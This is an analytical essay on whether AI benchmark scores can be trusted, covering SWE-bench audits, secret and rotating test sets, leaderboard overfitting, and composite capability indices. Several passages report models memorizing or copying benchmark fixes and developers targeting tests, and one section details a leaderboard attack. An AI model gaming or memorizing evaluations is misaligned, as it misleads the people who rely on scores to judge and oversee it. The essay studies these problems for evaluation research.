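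OpenAI deliberately picked tasks on which a strong model struggled, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score around 84%, only slightly above the best published result. The easiest way to score higher would be to remember the original fixes.

There is evidence that models memorized some of the repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not. To find other memorized repairs, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some away, though another model checked the strongest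 cases for such leaks.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. That is reasonable for the last few points, but the audit gives much less reason to doubt the earlier gains, since it concentrated on tasks that strong models were still failing.

### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that they cover four programming languages instead of one. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation.

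OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. An earlier independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

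Many of the flaws resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, with overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions. But some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents considered them the main fault in 4.1%.

These figures make a score of 80.3% look suspicious. Excluding tasks with lenient tests, the engineers' count leaves about 25% of the benchmark where a correct repair might fail, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only about 75%. A higher score doesn't prove memorization, because a model may guess a conventional name or happen to satisfy a strict test. But some models did copy solutions, which they found in the projects' records of past changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,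 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would help buyers without burdening developers much, and would show how much of the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores remains without the broken tasks.

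### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

Passing the tests is still only a stand-in for approval by a software project's maintainers, the people who look after the code and decide whether to accept each change. To compare the two standards, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

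The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. To make that adjustment, METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

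Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted failures. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't measure these faults, which burden whoever has to maintain the code later. In an earlier METR study of 18 much larger changes, METR's own staff reviewed the code and also found that code which passed its tests often wasn't ready to use.

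Competition may have little to do with this gap. SWE-bench has never scored the quality of code, so its scores would have exceeded the acceptance rate even if no developer had trained for it. If targeting were to blame, we would expect the gap to grow as developers trained harder. The benchmark score did rise faster than the acceptance rate, by about 10 percentage points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR considered only models that were the best available at their release.

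METR also cautions that the models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after criticism. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's rejection rate may well be lower.

| Condition | What went wrong on the SWE-bench tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The claim goes no further than the task | Buyers took scores as proof that a model was ready for their own work | Conclusions too broad |
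| The cases cover the situations of use | Models had seen or could look up some of the repairs | Scores too high |
| The scorer accepts only real success | Incomplete and harmful changes passed | Scores too high |
| No unmeasured loss | Code passed that maintainers would not want to keep | Scores exceed the value of the work |

The table omits the strict tests because they reject good work, which makes scores too low. These tests still make the benchmark a worse target, because training for a higher score rewards memorization when a correct repair that a model worked out itself fails and a memorized one passes.

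These failures are not a reason to stop training models to repair software. Fresh tasks, better tests, and reviews by people who would have to maintain the code all make the target more like the actual work. They also make each score more expensive. A maintainer's time costs far more than an automated test, and reinforcement learning needs a scorer that can judge thousands of attempts.

### Why general ability falls outside the reply

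The reply holds fully for single achievements, such as a proved theorem or a faster version of a program that someone will run unchanged. It can also hold for a repeated job if the tests sample that job well and the scoring is sound. Few published benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions. Bean and colleagues found few complete real-world tasks in their review, and even a realistic task may be scored poorly, as happened with SWE-bench.

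"Reasoning", "mathematics" and "software engineering" are names for open-ended ranges of work, so any test of them is a sample, and Koretz's objection applies. If a developer trains a model on the kind of problem in the sample, the model may improve across the whole range or only on that kind of problem, and the score rises in both cases. Epoch AI expects progress on its Erdős problems to go along with progress in mathematics generally, but accepts that the inference isn't airtight. Inferences beyond mathematics are weaker still, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which can solve the hardest mathematical problems might struggle to plan a wedding.

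Training on a narrow task can produce broad ability. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years ago, OpenAI researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on school word problems, slightly below the 60% scored by children aged nine to twelve. Developers kept training on mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and their models now prove new theorems. Models also became much larger in those years, so the training doesn't explain all of the improvement. No one could have known from the school test alone that the improvement would extend so far. The evidence came from later success on very different problems.

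## Secret and regularly replaced test items

A developer can't train a model on answers that nobody outside the testing organization has. An evaluator can prevent such training with a held-out set (test items kept from developers) or item rotation (regularly replacing items with new ones of the same kind). Either method would have made it much harder for models to copy or remember repairs on the SWE-bench tests. But each use of a secret test reveals a little information about it, and changing the items makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

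### How wrong a held-out score can be

The case for secrecy rests on a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply to leaderboards. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ test items at random and scores $k$ models that developers finished before seeing any results. The chance that at least one score differs from the model's true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

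$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 items, the limit is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.3 for a thousand models and 9.4 for a million. (The usual margin of sampling error is smaller, about two points for a score of 85%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any score.) The limit grows so slowly with $k$ that a test can rank a huge number of models, as long as nobody built them using earlier results from the same items.

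Secret items are expensive, so secret tests are often small. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a fully private set of 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). With 120 items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error in a single model's score to 12.4 points at 95% confidence.

### How repeated scores reveal the answers

Developers usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. The changed model then depends on the test items, so the inequality no longer applies.

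Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this and requires no skill at the task. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, an entrant submits 1,000 randomly filled answer sheets and keeps the ones that score at least 50%. The final entry answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do. The kept sheets beat chance by only about 1.3 points on average, but a majority vote among some 500 of them combines these small advantages. The final entry would score about 71% on this test and 50% on any other. This error of 21 points compares with a limit of 7.3 points for 1,000 entries fixed in advance.

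In general, the inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The limit in Gallego's experiment on program speed has the same form, so the attack produces about as much inflation as this kind of feedback allows.

Ordinary caution can have a similar effect to submitting random answers, which no serious developer does. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, used the held-out data to confirm each one, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's mistake was to use the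 same held-out data to confirm the attributes and to test the classifier.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less. Their procedure, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The evaluator sets a step size, for example one percentage point.
2. The evaluator scores each new entry privately on the held-out items.
3. If the score beats the entrant's published best by more than one step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
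4. If it doesn't, the evaluator just repeats the old best score.

An entrant who submits random answer sheets now gets the same reply almost every time. With a one-point step, the published best can improve only about a hundred times, however many entries arrive. Anyone could therefore write down the whole history of the contest by listing those few improvements. Since there are relatively few possible histories, Blum and Hardt can apply Hoeffding's inequality to every entry in all of them. They prove that after $k$ entries the published best is, with high probability, within an error of order

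$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true best. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$.

These formulas describe how the error grows, but the actual guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 1,000 items and 1,000 entries, the proof limits the error only to about 35 points, even with the best step size. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own step size from the statistical noise in the comparison, its scores stayed close to the truth. Scores published to five decimal places, as on Kaggle, quickly became inflated under the same kind of attack.

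They also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 entries and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Entrants had barely overfitted in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed.

An entrant with several accounts gets several sets of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that tests many variants of a model under different names would have the same advantage.

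### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets people query the same data many more times. It requires a public practice set from the same source as the secret items. When a developer asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm computes the model's score on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the secret score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of secret scores, it stops answering. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so nobody can work out its exact value.

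The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person in the data. Here it hides the influence of any one test item. For $m$ questions and a budget of $B$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth with probability $1-\beta$, until the budget runs out, if the number of secret items is at least of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

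The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of items, but the number that expose overfitting is limited to slightly less than quadratic growth. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to relax this restriction.

In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within four points of the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. As with the Ladder, the proof requires far more data than the experiments used. With the proof's constants, guaranteeing answers within five points for 1,000 questions takes about seven million secret items, even if the budget is one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not intended for direct use.

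Thresholdout also doesn't suit benchmarks that come without practice items. A simpler defence is to limit how often entries are tested. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, used one secret set of items for the live leaderboard and a second set to score entries just once, after the contest closed. In its policy for commercial models, it also tells developers not to expect repeated tests for improving a model.

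### Who owns the questions

These guarantees all assume that developers learn about the items only through scores. But one developer owned the items in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December.

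The terms caused a dispute in January 2025. Most of the mathematicians who spoke up had expected only Epoch AI to use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* advised Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing.

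A written ban on training would have been easier to enforce, but it would still have left several other uses open. A developer that can read the problems can use them to choose between candidate models or to decide what practice problems to write. People at OpenAI denied using the data to guide the development of o3, but the critics objected that outsiders had no way to check.

Holding back 50 solutions is only a partial safeguard. OpenAI still receives the statements of those problems, so it could focus its training on the areas of mathematics they cover or try to work out the answers itself. Epoch AI was also still preparing this set when it published the terms, weeks after the o3 announcement. Rival developers had no access to any of the private problems, so an advantage gained from them could have changed the ranking as well as inflated OpenAI's score.

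### Errors in a test that few people can read

Anyone can check the answers to a public benchmark. FrontierMath's problems were private and took specialists hours or days to solve, so few people were both able and allowed to check the answers.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it addressed errors in 42% of problems.

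| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction and the rankings broadly held, so the errors seem to have lowered all the models' scores similarly. The errors could still have favoured a developer whose model had learned the solutions, including the mistakes.

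The review also suggests that secrecy and accuracy will conflict less in future, since an AI model can check problems that Epoch AI can't show to many people. But if a company's own model checks the problems on that company's servers, they could leak that way too.

Broken items are easier to find in ARC Prize's benchmark than in research mathematics, because ARC Prize designs its tasks for ordinary people. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, it paid about 500 members of the public to try the puzzle games. If people can learn and finish a game, it has a solution.

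### Tests on the developer's own servers

Most leading models run only on computers their developers control, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore divides its hidden tasks into two sets. It sends the "semi-private" set to outside companies and shows the private set to only a few trusted parties.

In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep any test data, but admits that some tasks may leak anyway. It takes donations from AI companies, but publishes their names and gives them no special access to the hidden tasks. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

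ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. It accepts a new result from an outside team on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within three points. The limit is ten points for ARC-AGI-1 and fifteen for ARC-AGI-3, where the public and hidden tasks differ more in difficulty. This check is similar to Thresholdout's comparison. It can detect a model that has merely memorized the public tasks, but not one that has learned both sets, because the two scores would agree. ARC Prize therefore treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, though the gap also shrinks when models become good enough to solve nearly all the tasks.

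The agreements on data retention ran into a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days, with no exemptions. The policy was meant to help it catch misuse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, Willison noted that Fable 5, one of Astra's main rivals, still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3.

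That same month, Anthropic introduced a new option with its next models that it says gives customers the same privacy as keeping no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. An evaluator still has to trust the company's claim. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers would remove that need, but the company would then have to trust the evaluator with its model.

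### One set of hidden games, two scores

Even if no item leaks, a score depends on the harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

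The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model keep its own notes from one move to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. The "provider adapter" harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
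| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for the change in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

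OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products, which is a good reason to think that the higher scores reflect something its customers get. But OpenAI looked for better settings after its models did badly, and a company that investigates the harness only when it dislikes a score will tend to find changes that raise its score.

The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures a model together with its developer's software, so scores from the two should not be compared directly. Many reports do this by setting Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch story did the same. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

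### Items newer than the model

Replacing test items regularly avoids some of the difficulties of secrecy, because an item that didn't exist when a model was trained can be public. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from contest websites, which regularly publish new ones, and records their publication dates, so readers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training.

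DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode, one of these sites, when problems dated from September 2023 or later than when they were older. Their results on problems from the other sites were steadier. This suggests that the models had trained on older LeetCode problems, since a general lack of skill would have affected their results on every site.

The problems might also have become harder. Roberts and colleagues addressed this possibility in 2023 by counting how often each programming problem appeared on the code-sharing website GitHub. GPT-4 was more likely to solve the problems that appeared often if they were published before its training cutoff, but it had no clear advantage on popular problems published later. If popular problems were just easier, GPT-4 should have done better on them in both periods.

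Annual mathematics contests also provide new test items. *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on contests soon after they take place. It found strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 AIME. The best models also did well on new and harder contests, so contamination had inflated their AIME scores but did not fully explain them.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with questions based on recent contests, research papers and news articles. The plan was to add and update questions every month. Every question has a definite answer that a computer can grade, which makes frequent updates practical but excludes work that needs human judgment.

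Computers can also generate variants of old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. GPT-4o scored about the same on the variants as on the originals, while some smaller models lost several points. A model that has memorized only the original answers will fail when the numbers change, but one that has memorized the steps may still succeed.

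All of these methods depend on dates, but developers don't always disclose when their training data end, and a model released next year may have trained on this year's contest. ARC Prize replaces its benchmark roughly once a year for this reason. Epoch AI instead corrected FrontierMath's existing problems, which didn't make them less familiar to OpenAI.

### Searching for questions that models get wrong

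Some evaluators look for new items that the best current model fails. Developers train the next model on those items, and the cycle repeats. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied how much progress this process can guarantee in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

In a simple version, each model fails at most 10% of ordinary items and at most 10% of the items that the previous model failed. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

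| Model | Items it fails |
|---|---|
| First | 1–100 |
| Second | 1–10 and 101–190 |
| Third | 1–10 and 191–280 |

Each model alone has an error rate of 10%, but the majority is wrong only on items 1 to 10, so the vote has an error rate of 1%. If the fourth model fails items 1 to 10 and 281 to 370, it satisfies both conditions, but the vote does not improve. Later models can follow the same pattern. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt prove that progress can stop in this way after three rounds, and that mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. They also describe a branching procedure that combines the results of several such sequences, which guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

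These are worst cases. A real developer might well notice that every model fails the same ten items and collect more like them. The theory also concerns the quality of the models the process produces, and a good way to improve models can be a poor way to measure them. If two equally good models each fail 10% of ordinary items, and their failures are unrelated, the first will score 0% on a set of items it failed and the second about 90%. To get comparable scores, an evaluator has to choose the new items without looking at which models fail them.

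### Comparing scores across versions

If one model scored 70% on last year's version of a test and another scores 70% on this year's, the two may still differ a lot in capability, because the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. Examination boards deal with this by including some items in both versions, a method known as linking.

| | Last year's test | This year's test | 40 shared items |
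|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | Not taken | 24 right (60%) |
| Model B | Not taken | 70% | 30 right (75%) |

On the shared items, A's odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's are 75 to 25, or 3, which is twice A's. A common and fairly simple method assumes that this ratio holds on other items too. On this year's test, B's odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so A's would have been half that, 1.17, or a score of 54%. On last year's test, B would have scored about 82%. The new test is therefore harder, and B is the better model.

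Suppose B's developer had trained it on 15 of the shared items. Without that training, B would have got about nine of those 15 right and 24 of the 40 overall, the same as A. The two models would then be equally capable and the two tests equally hard. The six extra right answers on leaked items would therefore produce an apparent gain of 12 points without any real progress, even though none of the new items had leaked.

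Shared items are also the most likely to leak. The evaluator retires other items after a year but has to keep using these, so they pass through more companies' servers and more people see them. Using fewer shared items limits the exposure but makes the comparison less precise. With 40 shared items, the 15-point difference between A and B already has a standard error of about 10 points.

Unlike examination boards, AI evaluators can give the new test to the old candidate. Model A's parameters haven't changed since last year, so it can't have learned this year's items. If it scores 54%, the new test is harder, and if it scores 70%, the shared items have probably leaked. The evaluator needs the same model and harness, which is easy if the model's parameters are published but impossible once a company withdraws a closed model. Epoch AI keeps results for the old version of FrontierMath's hardest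 tier on a separate page, and models with results on both versions can link the two.

An old model's scores don't help relate a new test's scale to an earlier one's if the new test is far too difficult for the model. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so its score is almost useless for this purpose.

### What developers can still practise

The main objection to both methods is that they don't stop developers from training models on the kind of task being tested. ARC Prize publishes tasks so that people can learn the format, and past contest papers are public too. A developer could train a model on thousands of puzzle games built in the style of ARC-AGI-3's public ones without seeing any hidden games. The model would probably do better on the hidden games and others of the same kind, but Hoeffding's inequality, the Ladder and Thresholdout don't support any conclusion about its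 ability to learn other unfamiliar tasks.

ARC Prize puts a company's model on its verified leaderboard only if the company earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push developers toward models that are good at many things. The rule may exclude small firms that train only for the puzzles, but it does little to stop a large company from training a general model and having it practise the puzzles as well. An evaluator needs results from other kinds of tests to tell whether such practice improved anything beyond the puzzles.

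## Broad sets of tests as a defence

Training a model on thousands of puzzles can raise its score on a puzzle benchmark but should do little for its scores in law or physics. If an evaluator combines a battery of many different tests into one score, perhaps only a generally better model can rank first. Two widely used AI rankings, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, rely on batteries. A battery protects a ranking only as long as developers have no single way to raise many of its scores at once.

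### How much ten tests add to one

Suppose a model's score on test $j$ is $g + e_j$. Here $g$ is general ability and $e_j$ is everything specific to that test, such as luck, special practice or a skill that matters nowhere else. Let both have a variance of 1 across models, and let $g$ be unrelated to the specific parts. A single test then has a correlation of 0.71 with general ability. If any two specific parts have a correlation of $r$, the mean of $n$ tests has a correlation with $g$ of

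$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r + (1-r)/n}}.$$

| Number of tests | Specific parts unrelated ($r = 0$) | Specific parts related ($r = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.88 |

Averaging scores across tests tends to cancel out the parts specific to each test when those parts are unrelated, but anything they have in common remains. If the specific parts of any two tests have a correlation of $r = 0.3$, averaging ten tests reduces the variance from those parts about as much as averaging 2.7 tests with unrelated parts, and averaging a thousand reduces it less than averaging four unrelated ones would.

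Practice with a format that several tests share can make the test-specific parts of their scores related. The newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study seem to have led on MMLU, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag because of practice with multiple choice, so a battery of those three tests would have counted the same advantage three times.

The result also depends on how much the models differ. Among rival flagship models, the variance of general ability might be a quarter as large, while the specific parts vary as much as before. Ten tests would then correlate with general ability at 0.85 if the specific parts were unrelated and at 0.64 if $r$ were 0.3. A set of tests is therefore least reliable for comparing models of similar ability, and these comparisons attract the most attention.

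### What a common factor proves

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined 77 base models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models, then the one that captured the most of what was left, and so on. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The paper also cites an earlier study by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

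Epoch AI later compared benchmark rankings in its own collection and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Its account swaps these last two figures in one passage, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.)

Both general ability and shared targeting would produce this agreement. In the battery model with ten tests and unrelated specific parts, any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and one factor explains 55% of the variation. If the correlation between the specific parts, $r$, rises to 0.3, the tests correlate at 0.65 and one factor explains 68.5%. The tests now agree more, but their average tracks general ability less well. Someone who attributed all the agreement to general ability would calculate that the average correlates with it at 0.97,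 when the true figure is 0.85.

A wide range of models also increases agreement, as in Desai and colleagues' comparison. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon results, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Predictions about different kinds of tasks are better evidence of general ability. Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that their method also predicted performance on complex tasks outside the original set more accurately than a model's size or training computation did. If the common factor had mainly reflected practice for the original tests, it should have predicted performance on other tasks poorly.

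The equal-practice experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt supports the same conclusion. If unequal practice had created the common factor, equal practice should have weakened it, but the factor became stronger. This is good evidence that the open models they tested differ in general ability. Evaluators can't give the leading closed models equal practice, so it is unclear how much of the agreement among those models comes from shared targeting.

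### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that draws on 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and developers stop reporting old tests once their models do too well on them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded that paper and two of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

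The index links the benchmarks through models that took several of them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that scores change quickly around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

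Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the scores alone and gives each model a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating. New results can change the ratings of old models, because Epoch AI refits the whole table at every update.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much a developer could raise a model's rating by practising for the tests. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of ten equally noisy benchmarks with a slope of 0.15. If practice lifts one score to 60%, the rating rises by about 0.3 points, a small gain compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If practice lifts all ten scores to 60%, the rating rises by 2.7 points. For a model with only four scores, one inflated score adds about 0.7 points. The index therefore resists practice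 for a single test fairly well, especially when a model has many results, but it has no protection against practice that raises every score.

Fitting many benchmarks to a common scale may even give more weight to the ones developers target. The fit estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives less weight to those whose scores stray far from the common scale. This is sensible if the benchmark is badly made, but a mistake if its scores differ because it is the only one that developers haven't trained for.

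Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimize for some of the benchmarks, which would make the index overrate their models. It cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the ratings understate how far those models are behind closed ones. Developers may also report only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Since the code is public, a developer can calculate a rating for each candidate model before choosing one to release. Anthropic keeps an internal version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary.

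Shared targeting would matter most for the index's main use, which is to measure the speed of AI progress. If every developer trained a little harder for benchmarks each year, all the new models would gain undeserved points, and progress would seem faster than it was even though the rankings looked sound. Ho and colleagues checked the scale against an outside measure by using it to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The combined scale thus predicts performance on METR's tasks better than a typical benchmark does, though the scale and the time horizons both rise with a model's release date, which makes a close fit easier to get.

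Ho and colleagues also concede that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models beat the scale's predictions on SWE-bench Verified and fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate ratings for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general rating of 155 and a mathematics rating of 160 is stronger in mathematics than expected from its other results.

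### How Artificial Analysis sets and changes its weights

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026.

| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks in office software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
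| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt v2, physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and avoiding false answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

With fixed weights, anyone can work out how much a higher score on one test would raise the overall score. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 53 points each to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 51 to Claude Opus 5. Ignoring rounding, Opus 5 could have matched them by gaining 20 percentage points on one test with a 10% weight. It could also have done so by gaining less than four percentage points on every public test, because those tests made up 55% of the weight.

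In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests from 40% to 45%, partly, it says, to prevent gaming. It also replaces tests often. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, as VentureBeat reported. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test it considered saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By October, none of the ten tests in January's version remained in the index unchanged. A developer that had spent months optimizing a model for one of them might have gained very little.

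Frequent changes make scores from different versions hard to compare, and even a change of grader can matter. When Artificial Analysis replaced several graders in August 2026, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and the leaders a month later.

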